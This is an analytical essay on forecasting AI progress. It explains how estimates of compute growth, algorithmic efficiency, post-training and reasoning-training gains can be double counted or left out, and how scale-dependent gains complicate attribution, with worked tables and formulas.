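Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models fits this explanation. On Anthropic's internal measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the comparison, gives two more scores. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.5 with nearly the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite having a lower loss than o3. Better pre-training thus added 10 points to GPT-4o's score, and o1's reasoning added 15.5.

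Figures from late 2026 are incomplete. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller. It attributes 43.8% of the larger model's cost to generating attempts at tasks, 12.7% to grading them and 43.5% to updating the weights. So more than half of this training cost went on running models, which is the same kind of work as inference.

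Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that this total includes reinforcement learning, but the total doesn't show how much. Shares of cost wouldn't show this either, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer who spent equally on both would do a third of the operations in reinforcement learning.

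Reinforcement learning's share of the training budget may not keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) calculates the best way to divide a budget between pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the best split, pre-training gets the largest share, and reinforcement learning's share first rises with the budget and then falls. The stages also depend on each other. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pre-training loss led to better results from reinforcement learning.

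### What more reinforcement learning buys

Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, it matters whether a tenfold increase in it improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that it helps far less. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so ten times more of it is worth only about three times more inference. Combining this with the older exchange rates, Ord estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

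The early gains nevertheless required little extra compute, because reinforcement learning started from such a small share of training. Raising its compute from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute is a tenfold increase, but raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning and pre-training use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total 5.5-fold.

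Epoch AI is more optimistic than Ord. In its account of GPT-5, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, whereas on Ord's figures it would be equivalent to increasing pre-training compute about 1.4-fold. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord estimated his slopes from a few points on charts whose details OpenAI kept private. It adds that better methods can make the slope steeper, and that OpenAI had little reason to optimise reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the cost.

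The evidence about slopes comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing methods of reinforcement learning, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the pass rate on mathematics problems, *R*, to the compute spent on reinforcement learning, *C*:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*K* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the initial pass rate and *K* is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* sets the curve's steepness. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, and it closely predicted the second half, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

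Some changes, such as those to how the method averages its errors and orders problems, mainly affected how fast a model approached its ceiling. Others raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, so the longer limit looked worse in short runs.

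When a method makes the curve steeper, its CEG depends on the score at which it is measured. Suppose two methods have the same start, ceiling and midpoint, but one has *B* = 1 and the other has *B* = 2. The steeper method needs a third as much compute as the other to achieve 90% of the possible gain, and a tenth as much to achieve 99%, but it needs three times as much to achieve 10%. When a method raises the ceiling, its CEG is undefined for any score above the old ceiling.

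Few researchers can afford training runs long enough to show performance levelling off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this sigmoid with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and both fitted the available data almost perfectly. Their predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the compute covered by that data, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

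Khatri and colleagues' improvements are algorithmic efficiency in the ordinary sense, since they get more out of each operation. But they apply to a stage of training that Aschenbrenner classified as unhobbling. Reasoning training now has its own compute and its own efficiency, and a forecaster who counts all of it as unhobbling can't record either.

### One reasoning model, entered three ways

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then adds reasoning training that uses another 20% of that compute. The new model generates ten times as many tokens, and its score matches what 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training would have achieved. These numbers are close to Ho and Berg's central case. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 10, and we can assume that half of it, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from thinking time.

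| Entered as | Training compute | Efficiency | Thinking time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhobbling | 0.08 OOMs | 0 | Not counted | 0.08 OOMs, plus a gain with no number |
| Efficiency | 0.08 OOMs | 0.92 OOMs | Included in efficiency | 1 OOM |
| Compute | 0.08 OOMs | 0 | 0.5 OOMs | 0.58 OOMs |

The unhobbling row leaves unhobbling out of the sum, as Aschenbrenner does. By this total, the model is barely ahead of its base model, which is reasonable only if the base model already had the abilities. The efficiency row credits the developer with methods about eight times better, but users get the full benefit only if they pay for ten times as many tokens. With thinking switched off, the efficiency gain would be 0.42 OOMs.

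The compute row counts only the compute that the developer and users used, with 2 OOMs of inference converted to 1 OOM of training. It falls 0.42 OOMs short of the measured gain, and that remainder has to go under efficiency or unhobbling. Without the conversion, the extra tokens would count as a full OOM and the total would be 1.08 OOMs. This would be close to the measured gain only because overcounting inference by 0.5 OOMs nearly offsets the missing 0.42.

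Suppose that reasoning training had taken as much compute as pre-training, as it reportedly did for Grok 4, and that the scores were the same. Training compute rises to 0.3 OOMs in every row. The efficiency entry falls to 0.7, so its total stays at 1 OOM. But the unhobbling total rises from 0.08 to 0.3 OOMs, which makes the model appear more advanced even though only its training compute has changed.

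## How one improvement gets counted twice

Each row of that table lists the gain from reasoning training under only one heading. But forecasters often take an efficiency figure from one study and an unhobbling figure from another, and both studies may have measured the same gain.

### Multiplying overlapping rates

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, and a forecaster uses Ho, Denain and colleagues' estimate from benchmark scores that efficiency grows sixfold a year. Effective compute then grows by 4 × 6, or 24 times a year. The forecaster also believes that RLHF, reasoning training and similar techniques add a factor of 3 a year, and multiplies by that to get 72. But the benchmark scores came from finished models, so the sixfold estimate already includes the gains from post-training, and the correct figure is still 24.

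The factor of 3 compounds each year, so an error that may look tolerable beside the wide range of efficiency estimates makes the forecast too high by a factor of 81 (3⁴) after four years. The forecaster expects 7.4 OOMs of growth instead of 5.5. This 1.9-OOM error is about as large as Aschenbrenner's best guess for all the efficiency gains between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.

The simplest correction is to drop the 3. A forecaster who wants to show post-training separately can split the 6 into 3 for post-training and 2 for everything else, and the total is still 24 (4 × 2 × 3). The 3 then has to come from the same benchmarks as the 6, because post-training might be worth a factor of 3 on mathematics but much less on the average of 38 benchmarks.

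The overlap can also be partial. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, for example, so a forecaster could fairly add the gains from those. In general:

yearly growth = *C* × *A* × *U*^(1 − *s*)

*C*, *A* and *U* are the yearly factors for compute, efficiency and unhobbling, and *s* is the share of the unhobbling gain, in OOMs, that the efficiency figure already includes. The example gives a combined yearly factor of 24 if *s* is 1 and 72 if *s* is 0. If *s* is one half, the right factor is about 42, and a forecast that uses 72 will be 9 times too high after four years.

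### MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, multiply three rates of this kind. They put the growth of training compute at 4.5 times a year and efficiency at 3, which together give "over 10x". They then add a further 3 for post-training enhancements and conclude that the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than 30-fold a year. (The exact product is 40.5.)

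Their efficiency figure comes from the loss-based study, which left out post-training, so the separate factor is much easier to defend. With a benchmark-based rate, the same calculation would count post-training twice:

| Efficiency | Post-training | Growth per year, with compute at 4.5× | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (loss) | None | 13.5× | 4.5 OOMs |
| 3× (loss) | 3× | 40.5× | 6.4 OOMs |
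| 6× (benchmarks) | None | 27× | 5.7 OOMs |
| 6× (benchmarks) | 3× | 81× | 7.6 OOMs |

The second row is their calculation, and the last row is the one to avoid. The second and third rows are both legitimate ways to include post-training. They differ by a factor of 1.5 a year, which is well within the uncertainty of any of these rates.

A little overlap remains even in the second row, because developers also use synthetic data, which MacAskill and Moorhouse list among the post-training enhancements, in pre-training, where it can lower loss. Multiplying the two 3s also assumes they measure the same thing, but one is a saving in the compute needed to predict text, and the other is presumably a gain on tasks users care about.

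They also apply the post-training factor to the period from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for which Aschenbrenner did not quantify unhobbling. They estimate that effective training compute grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold. Because most post-training enhancements arrived after GPT-3, they apply a factor of 3 a year to the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. This multiplies their estimate by about 20, or 1.3 OOMs, and brings the total closer to ten million-fold.

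MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of how fast the "AI population" could grow is less secure. This population is the number of copies of a model that companies could run at a fixed level of ability. They put its growth at 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model falls 10-fold and the compute available to run models grows 2.5-fold. They then note that the "purported" 3-fold gain from post-training would raise the total to 75-fold.

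The 10-fold fall is based mainly on prices for a given score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In late 2022, a GPT-3.5 model that scored 64.8% cost $20 per million tokens. By early 2025, a Llama model that scored 73% cost about $0.04. Any advance in post-training that helped the smaller Llama model reach that score is already part of the price fall, so the 75 includes it twice. The overlap may be small if post-training does little to raise scores on a test of knowledge.

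### Where the factor of 3 comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse took their post-training rate from the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024 by multiplying annual growth factors of 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for efficiency and 3 for post-training. The 2.8 is the loss-based rate, so the calculation has the same structure as MacAskill and Moorhouse's. Anthropic cited a source for each of the first two numbers and labelled the third an "informal estimate".

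The guess affected one of the policy's thresholds for stronger safeguards, which was AI that could produce two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic calculated this as 35², which it rounded to 1,000. Without the unexplained post-training factor of 3, the threshold would have been about 140, so the factor raised it roughly ninefold before rounding.

Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training and to test a model again after a fourfold increase. It had no metric yet for the effect of post-training work (fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding), so for that it would test again after six months. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the 35-fold estimate. The 3 is therefore a rough judgement by people with good private data, and forecasters who cite it shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

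### The same evidence under two headings

Double counting can also start before anyone multiplies rates, when an account uses one set of test results as evidence for two terms. To show how much algorithmic efficiency matters, Aschenbrenner charts the cost of scoring about 50% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. He reports that it fell nearly 1,000-fold in less than two years. A footnote in *Situational Awareness* gives the two-step calculation.

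Minerva, Google's fine-tuned version of PaLM, scored 50.3% in 2022 by answering each question 64 times and submitting the most common answer. GPT-4 needed only one answer per question. Generating 64 answers costs less than 64 times as much as generating one, because the model processes the prompt only once, so Aschenbrenner estimated that the step from Minerva to GPT-4 cut the cost 20-fold. Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 54.9% at a price per token 57 to 85 times lower than GPT-4's. He reduced that factor to 30 in case Flash wrote longer answers. Multiplying 20 by 30 gives a total reduction of 600-fold, or 2.8 OOMs.

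Much of the first step comes from no longer having to sample 64 answers. GPT-4 scored 42.5% before its release and 52.9% in early 2023, so an earlier version would not have qualified for the comparison. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain that rise. If it came from post-training or better prompting, then what he calls unhobbling helped produce the fall in cost that he counts as efficiency.

A few pages later, he lists GPT-4's further rise from about 50% to 72% on MATH as unhobbling, because an OpenAI researcher attributed it to post-training. He also lists gains from about 40% to 50% on GPQA and of nearly 100 points on LMSys, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' preferences. MATH, GPQA and LMSys are also among the tests he uses to argue that the much cheaper Flash is close to GPT-4's level, which he counts as efficiency. Google may have used better post-training to get a small model to that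 level, as OpenAI did to improve GPT-4.

An improvement gets counted twice when someone converts both pieces of evidence into OOMs and adds them. Aschenbrenner's own total doesn't have this problem because it leaves out unhobbling. He also warns that savings in inference may not match savings in training.

To avoid counting an improvement twice, a researcher has to hold either efficiency or unhobbling fixed while measuring the other. Comparing base models with the same prompt and number of samples measures efficiency. Comparing one base model before and after post-training measures unhobbling. Suppose better base models cut the cost of a 50% score by a factor of 60, and post-training cut it by another factor of 10. The forecaster could then enter 60 and 10, whose product is the observed 600. Entering 600 and 10 would count post-training twice and give 6,000.

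Longer context is another example, since Aschenbrenner calls it both unhobbling and an efficiency gain. He notes that a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant text can beat a much larger one with 4,000. Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the gain could be large.

The loss-based rate of 0.43 OOMs a year already includes part of the benefit of longer context. A rough estimate is that longer context accounts for 10% to 60% of the reduction in loss. If the same share applies to compute, it accounts for 0.04 to 0.26 OOMs a year. A forecaster who uses the loss-based rate and then adds the full benefit of longer context as unhobbling would, over four years, count between 0.2 and 1 OOM twice. Because that range is so wide, subtracting the overlap is difficult. It is safer to leave longer context under efficiency and count as unhobbling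 only the new uses it allows, such as working with a whole codebase.

### Multiplying the gains of single techniques

A forecaster might instead estimate the total gain from unhobbling by multiplying the compute-equivalent gains of individual techniques. Davidson and colleagues' survey covers five types of enhancement, and a modest fivefold gain from each would give a total of 3,125, or 3.5 OOMs. That equals Aschenbrenner's lower estimate for the entire growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

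Multiplying the gains from two techniques overstates their combined gain if the techniques share a part. Aschenbrenner introduces scaffolding as "CoT++", where CoT stands for chain-of-thought. A scaffold in which one model makes a plan, another proposes solutions and a third criticises them already includes chain-of-thought, because the models write out their reasoning. If chain-of-thought and the scaffold each have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 over a plain prompt, most of the scaffold's gain may come from chain-of-thought. Multiplying the two gains to get 100 would then count chain-of-thought twice.

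Suppose that on the earlier test, where scores rise by 10 points per OOM, chain-of-thought alone adds 10 points and majority voting alone adds 8. Their CEGs are 10 and about 6.3, and the product is about 63. If the two together add only 12 points, because both mostly correct the same careless mistakes, their joint CEG is 10^1.2, or about 16. The product is therefore too high by a factor of about 4.

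Measuring each technique with the earlier ones already in place avoids the double counting. In the example, voting adds 2 points on top of chain-of-thought, for a CEG of 1.6, and 10 × 1.6 gives the right total of 16. The survey's figure for InstructGPT works the same way. OpenAI applied RLHF to a model that had already learned from demonstrations, so multiplying the factors for the two stages doesn't count anything twice, whatever other problems the figure has.

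Researchers have little data on how well most enhancements combine. To get it, they would need to test enhancements together as well as individually. Techniques can also strengthen or weaken each other even when they have no component in common. This makes it hard to tell how much each one contributes, but it isn't double counting.

### Faster chips and busier chips

Compute and efficiency can overlap even before unhobbling is considered. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei calls improvements "compute multipliers" and defines them by cost. With a multiplier of 2, a company that would have spent $10 million to reach a given score on a coding task can reach it for $5 million. His examples are better architectures and better ways of running a model on its hardware, and he adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect. In 2020 his team estimated the gain from algorithms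 alone at 1.68 times a year, and he guessed that the figure by January 2025 was "maybe ~4x/year".

Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the figure of a fourfold gain each year probably involves a lot of double counting. At that rate, the gain over the seven years that Amodei had been working on transformers would be about 16,000-fold. Byrnes finds far less than that in the core learning algorithm, and he suspects that much of the rest came from hardware optimisations, which can't keep multiplying for years.

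His main example concerns utilisation, the share of its chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a company runs at 60%. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation falls to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. They might well record a multiplier of 1.5, but an outsider would see more chips and the same utilisation as before.

If the company doubled its chips, the number of operations it could perform in a month also doubled. A forecaster who records 2 for compute and 1.5 for algorithms multiplies them and gets 3. To get the right answer, the forecaster can count the operations actually performed, which gives 2, and add no separate factor for algorithms. The forecaster can also multiply the growth in operations at 40% utilisation, which is 1.33, by the engineers' 1.5.

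Byrnes's other example is quantisation, which means using fewer bits for each number in a calculation. A company buys chips that are faster at low precision, and its engineers adapt the training method so that the model performs almost as well. If costs fall by a factor of 1.3, the engineers could credit their method while an outside observer credits the chips. A forecaster who uses both accounts would count the same factor of 1.3 twice.

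A commenter on an earlier version of Byrnes's essay, which had allowed up to a 20-fold gain from optimisations, replied with figures for utilisation in large training runs:

| Model or system | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 | 46% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | about 16,000 | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 | 39% |

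The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, and there is no steady rise. The commenter concluded that most optimisation work only offsets the growing overhead of communication between chips. Byrnes accepted this and rewrote that part of the essay. The data support his accounting, because engineering that keeps utilisation steady as clusters grow is already included when forecasters count operations. But five runs by different developers can't show what happened inside Anthropic.

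Other commenters thought Byrnes had misread Amodei, who gave 4 as the current rate, not the average over seven years. If the rate had been 1.68 a year for four years and 4 a year for the next three, the total would be about 500. Byrnes thought this reading was too generous. Amodei had written that companies occasionally find multipliers of about 10, and three of those would multiply to 1,000, so Byrnes put the implied total at 3,000 or more. He also expected progress to have been easier in 2020, when researchers had tried fewer ideas, but a commenter pointed out that far more people now work on the problem.

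Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows more about it than almost anyone. His charge of double counting is a conjecture about what went into Amodei's guess. The risk of double counting is clearer for forecasters who reuse the figure of 4. If it includes cheaper hardware, which Byrnes puts at about 30% a year, then multiplying it by growth in operations counts the hardware gain twice, because cheaper hardware is one reason that operations grow. Dividing out the hardware gain leaves 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1.

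Amodei's figure of 4 probably doesn't include reasoning training, which he discusses separately as "shifting the paradigm". A forecaster could therefore add a factor for reasoning training to his rate with less risk of counting it twice than with a benchmark-based rate, which is more likely to include it already.

### Leaving out the teacher

A distilled model seems to need little training compute when the compute used to train its teacher is left out. If BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3, a saving of about 33 times, but anyone starting from nothing would need 103. Distillation therefore saves no training compute if the teacher is used to train only one model. If ten distilled models share one teacher, each one's share of the total is 13 units and the saving is about 8 times.

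Distillation leads to double counting when the teacher model is also part of the trend in training compute. Suppose last year's best model took 100 units of compute to train. This year its developer uses the same methods to train a model with 1,000 units, then distils it into a small model that takes 3 units and matches last year's best. Training compute has grown 10-fold, and a study of the least compute needed for a fixed level of performance finds a 33-fold efficiency gain. A forecaster who multiplies them gets 330, but the teacher's extra compute produced both gains, and this year's best model is ahead of last year's by only the 10-fold increase in compute.

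The effect can recur every year, because small models improve whenever their teachers do. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason the price of a given level of performance keeps falling.

Distillation from larger models can't be the only reason prices have fallen. Amodei states that Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without using any larger or more expensive model. Yet 15 months after GPT-4's release, it beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. That is equivalent to the price falling by a factor of about 6 per year, though better hardware and stronger competition can also lower prices.

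Forecasters can exclude distilled models or add a share of the teacher's compute to each student. Excluding them suits a forecast of the best models, which usually have no larger teacher. For a forecast of how soon a small company could copy today's best model, the full compute saving from distillation is the right figure, because the company doesn't have to pay for the teacher. But forecasters shouldn't multiply that saving by the growth of the largest training runs.

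### Gains that neither figure includes

A forecaster who is careful not to count a gain twice can leave it out altogether. This is most likely to happen with better training data. A forecaster who follows Aschenbrenner will count better data as efficiency and not as unhobbling, but an efficiency rate based on loss misses most of the improvement in a model's answers to exam questions. If that missing gain were a factor of 2 a year, the forecast would be 16 times too low after four years.

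Post-training can be left out of a forecast in the same way. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer used the 35-fold estimate. It illustrated a normal year of progress with a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, or ninefold in total, and a year at double that rate with an 81-fold total. These numbers are only an example, and Anthropic doesn't specify how it would measure the efficiency gain. A gain measured by benchmark scores would include post-training, but one measured by loss would not. If post-training added a further threefold gain each year, a forecast that copied the example and used the loss-based measure would be 81 times too low after four years.

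To check whether a technique has been counted twice or left out, one can ask which estimates would be lower if nobody had invented it. Without reasoning training, both a benchmark-based efficiency rate and a separate estimate for unhobbling would be lower, so combining them counts it twice. A loss-based rate and an estimate for RLHF and tools would not change much without exam-style training data, so both leave it out.

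A forecaster can avoid much of this sorting by using a single rate for all improvements in training. Anson Ho's best guess at Epoch AI is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, after accounting for all training compute, including post-training. Multiplying this rate by fourfold annual growth in compute gives 40 times a year. That total already includes gains from RLHF and reasoning training, so adding a factor for either would count them twice. The compute figure also has to include post-training, or it will omit the growth of reasoning training.

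## Gains that depend on scale, and why shares are not unique

A single rate for all training improvements avoids double counting, but forecasters often also want to know how much each cause contributed to past progress. When causes interact, this question has more than one correct answer. For example, a new method may help a large model far more than a small one. Part of the gain then exists only because developers had both the method and the compute, and forecasters can credit that part to either one without double counting.

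### A shifted curve and a steeper one

A better method that only shifts the curve of capability against training compute gives the same gain at every scale. Epoch AI's Anson Ho contrasts this with a method that makes the curve steeper, so its gain grows with compute.

Suppose two methods both score 30 with 10²² FLOP. The old one gains 10 points per OOM of compute and the new one gains 15:

| Training compute | Old method | New method | CEG of the new method |
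|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 | 90 | 100 |

In general, if the slopes are *b*₀ and *b*₁ and the lines cross at compute *C*₀:

log₁₀ CEG = (*b*₁/*b*₀ − 1) × log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀)

If a developer adopts the new method at 10²² FLOP and then trains with ten times more compute each year, efficiency relative to the old method rises about 3.2-fold a year. A study that tracks efficiency by release date would record steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody invented anything after the new method. The formula for effective compute, *E* = *A* × *C*, still holds, but *A* depends on *C*, so a developer who cuts compute also loses some efficiency.

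### The search for a 22,000-fold gain

Ho finds the usual estimates of progress hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. At his best guess of tenfold a year, efficiency would have grown a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Better data could explain some of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues investigated the algorithms. They started from a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which they calculated by applying the loss-based trend to that period.

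They began with ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range, to before each layer's main calculation reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.9. The Adam optimiser reduced it by a factor of 1.7 compared with an older procedure, and rotary encodings, which mark each token's position, reduced it by a factor of 1.4. Other changes had smaller effects, and the total reduction was less than a factor of 10.

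Gundlach and colleagues then searched other papers for innovations they hadn't tested, such as mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's weights for each token. They estimated that these contributed less than another factor of 10. In total, they could account for less than 2 of the 4.3 OOMs at small scales.

If the gains measured by individual ablations had multiplied, reverting four components at once would have raised the compute requirement 3.55-fold, but it raised it only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. An ablation can therefore exaggerate a component's importance, because it also measures how badly the old component fits with the new ones.

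The larger gains appeared in experiments with transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, up to about 30 million parameters. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The choice of optimiser and the other changes to the transformer since 2017 hardly affected the slope of the scaling curve.

They describe each family of models with a curve:

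*L* = 1.9 + *k* *C*^(−*α*)

*L* is loss and *k* is a constant. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent *α* is about 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as *C*^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

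The other scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and data, whose effect Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas. A 2020 rule puts most extra compute into larger models, while the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases model size and data about equally. The two rules give similar results around 10²⁰ FLOP, but the newer one is almost 10 times as efficient at the largest scales Gundlach and colleagues considered.

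Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects along the historical growth in training compute. With the smaller gains added, the total by 2023 was 6,930-fold, and they attribute close to 90% of it, measured in orders of magnitude, to the two scale-dependent changes. The remaining gap of about 3.2-fold could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small innovations.

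This could explain why the loss-based study found such fast progress. Its main equation gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents, so it can't represent one curve as steeper than the other. The transformer's advantage grew as compute rose steadily over the period, and the equation could attribute that growth only to the passage of time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned that their extrapolation neglected scale dependence. They also tried versions with exponents that changed over time, and these predicted almost as well as the main equation.

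### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the extrapolation extends to about 10²³ FLOP. Over six orders of magnitude, an advantage that grows as *C*^0.39 increases about 200-fold, so most of the transformer's estimated gain lies at scales where nobody trained an LSTM for comparison. Ho notes that the scale dependence might change with scale, so the curves could bend within the extrapolated range.

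A November 2026 revision of the paper gives an extrapolated total of 3,360, which would leave a gap of about 6.5. It also tests making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860 if the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if the constant *k* stays fixed instead. The second test is less informative because it also changes the losses predicted within the range of the experiments, but even the first leaves an uncertainty of nearly two OOMs.

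Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap too. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years tuning transformers. Gundlach and colleagues also did not vary the training data or study post-training. There is good evidence that transformers benefit more from compute than LSTMs do, but it is little help in determining whether that advantage amounted to a factor of 500 or 30,000.

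### Progress compared with what?

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on which older method one chooses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern transformers with mixture-of-experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a constant factor of 2, so the growth rate is zero. That second result depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts helps equally at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two later studies of mixture-of-experts, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute.

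The same article separates the gain that depended on growing compute from the gain that didn't. Gundlach and colleagues' original figures imply a 21,400-fold improvement (4.3 OOMs) from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it did historically. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same innovations give only a 155-fold improvement (2.2 OOMs).

The 2.1-OOM difference required both the new algorithms and the extra compute. One can call it algorithmic progress, because LSTMs would not have produced it, or a benefit of compute, because small transformers would not have produced it either. If we divide the gains only between algorithms and compute, we can credit algorithms with either 4.3 OOMs or 2.2, and the experiments can't show which is right.

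### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

The paper *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, divides innovations into compute-independent methods, which give similar gains at small and large scales, and compute-dependent methods, which help a lot at large scales but help little or even do harm at small ones. From published results, the researchers estimated a CEG of 20 to 50 for the transformer, which they classed as compute-dependent, and about 1.7 each for rotary encodings and layer normalisation, which they classed as compute-independent.

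They also tested several methods on two sizes of a small GPT-2-style model, one with about 50 million parameters and the other with about 110 million:

| Method | Class | CEG, smaller model | CEG, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token uses only some earlier tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
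| Rotary encodings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, plus a faster attention program | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The compute-dependent methods wasted compute in the smaller model and had roughly no net effect in the larger one. This fits the classification, but neither method produced a net gain at either size, so the experiment doesn't show the large benefits that are supposed to come with scale. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, and would soon disappear if it kept falling at that pace. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped every run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in a full run.

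Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, accepts that scale dependence is a continuum and that the two classes are a simplification. Josephson describes hardware and algorithms as complements, since large amounts of compute make new kinds of algorithm worth using. The benefit of each then depends on how much there is of the other, so a fixed share for either is hard to define.

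### Unhobbling and model size

Neither set of experiments covers chain-of-thought, RLHF or reasoning training, but the gains from these techniques also depend on the model. Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought mostly helped large models. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and sometimes did worse than when they answered directly.

Reasoning training needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If developers sample 16 answers to each problem, a model that is right 5% of the time will get at least one correct answer on about 56% of problems, while a model that is right once in 100,000 attempts will get one on about one problem in 6,000. Developers could probably have run the same procedure on GPT-2 and seen no benefit on hard mathematics. Forethought also reports that small models level off at much lower scores than large ones under this kind of training, but finds no study that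 measures the training's CEG across a range of scales.

The case for dependence on scale is weaker for RLHF. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's, and that model was slightly smaller than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. RLHF might therefore have made GPT-2 better at following simple instructions, though it would hardly have made it useful for programming. How much a technique's gains depend on scale therefore varies with the task as well as the technique.

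### The order of attribution

Suppose a small model scores 10 on a mathematics test. It still scores 10 with chain-of-thought, because its steps are mostly wrong. A model trained with much more compute scores 30 without chain-of-thought and 60 with it. Explaining the 50-point gain from 10 to 60 requires dividing it between compute and chain-of-thought.

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to chain-of-thought |
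|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 20 | 30 |
| Chain-of-thought first | 50 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 35 | 15 |

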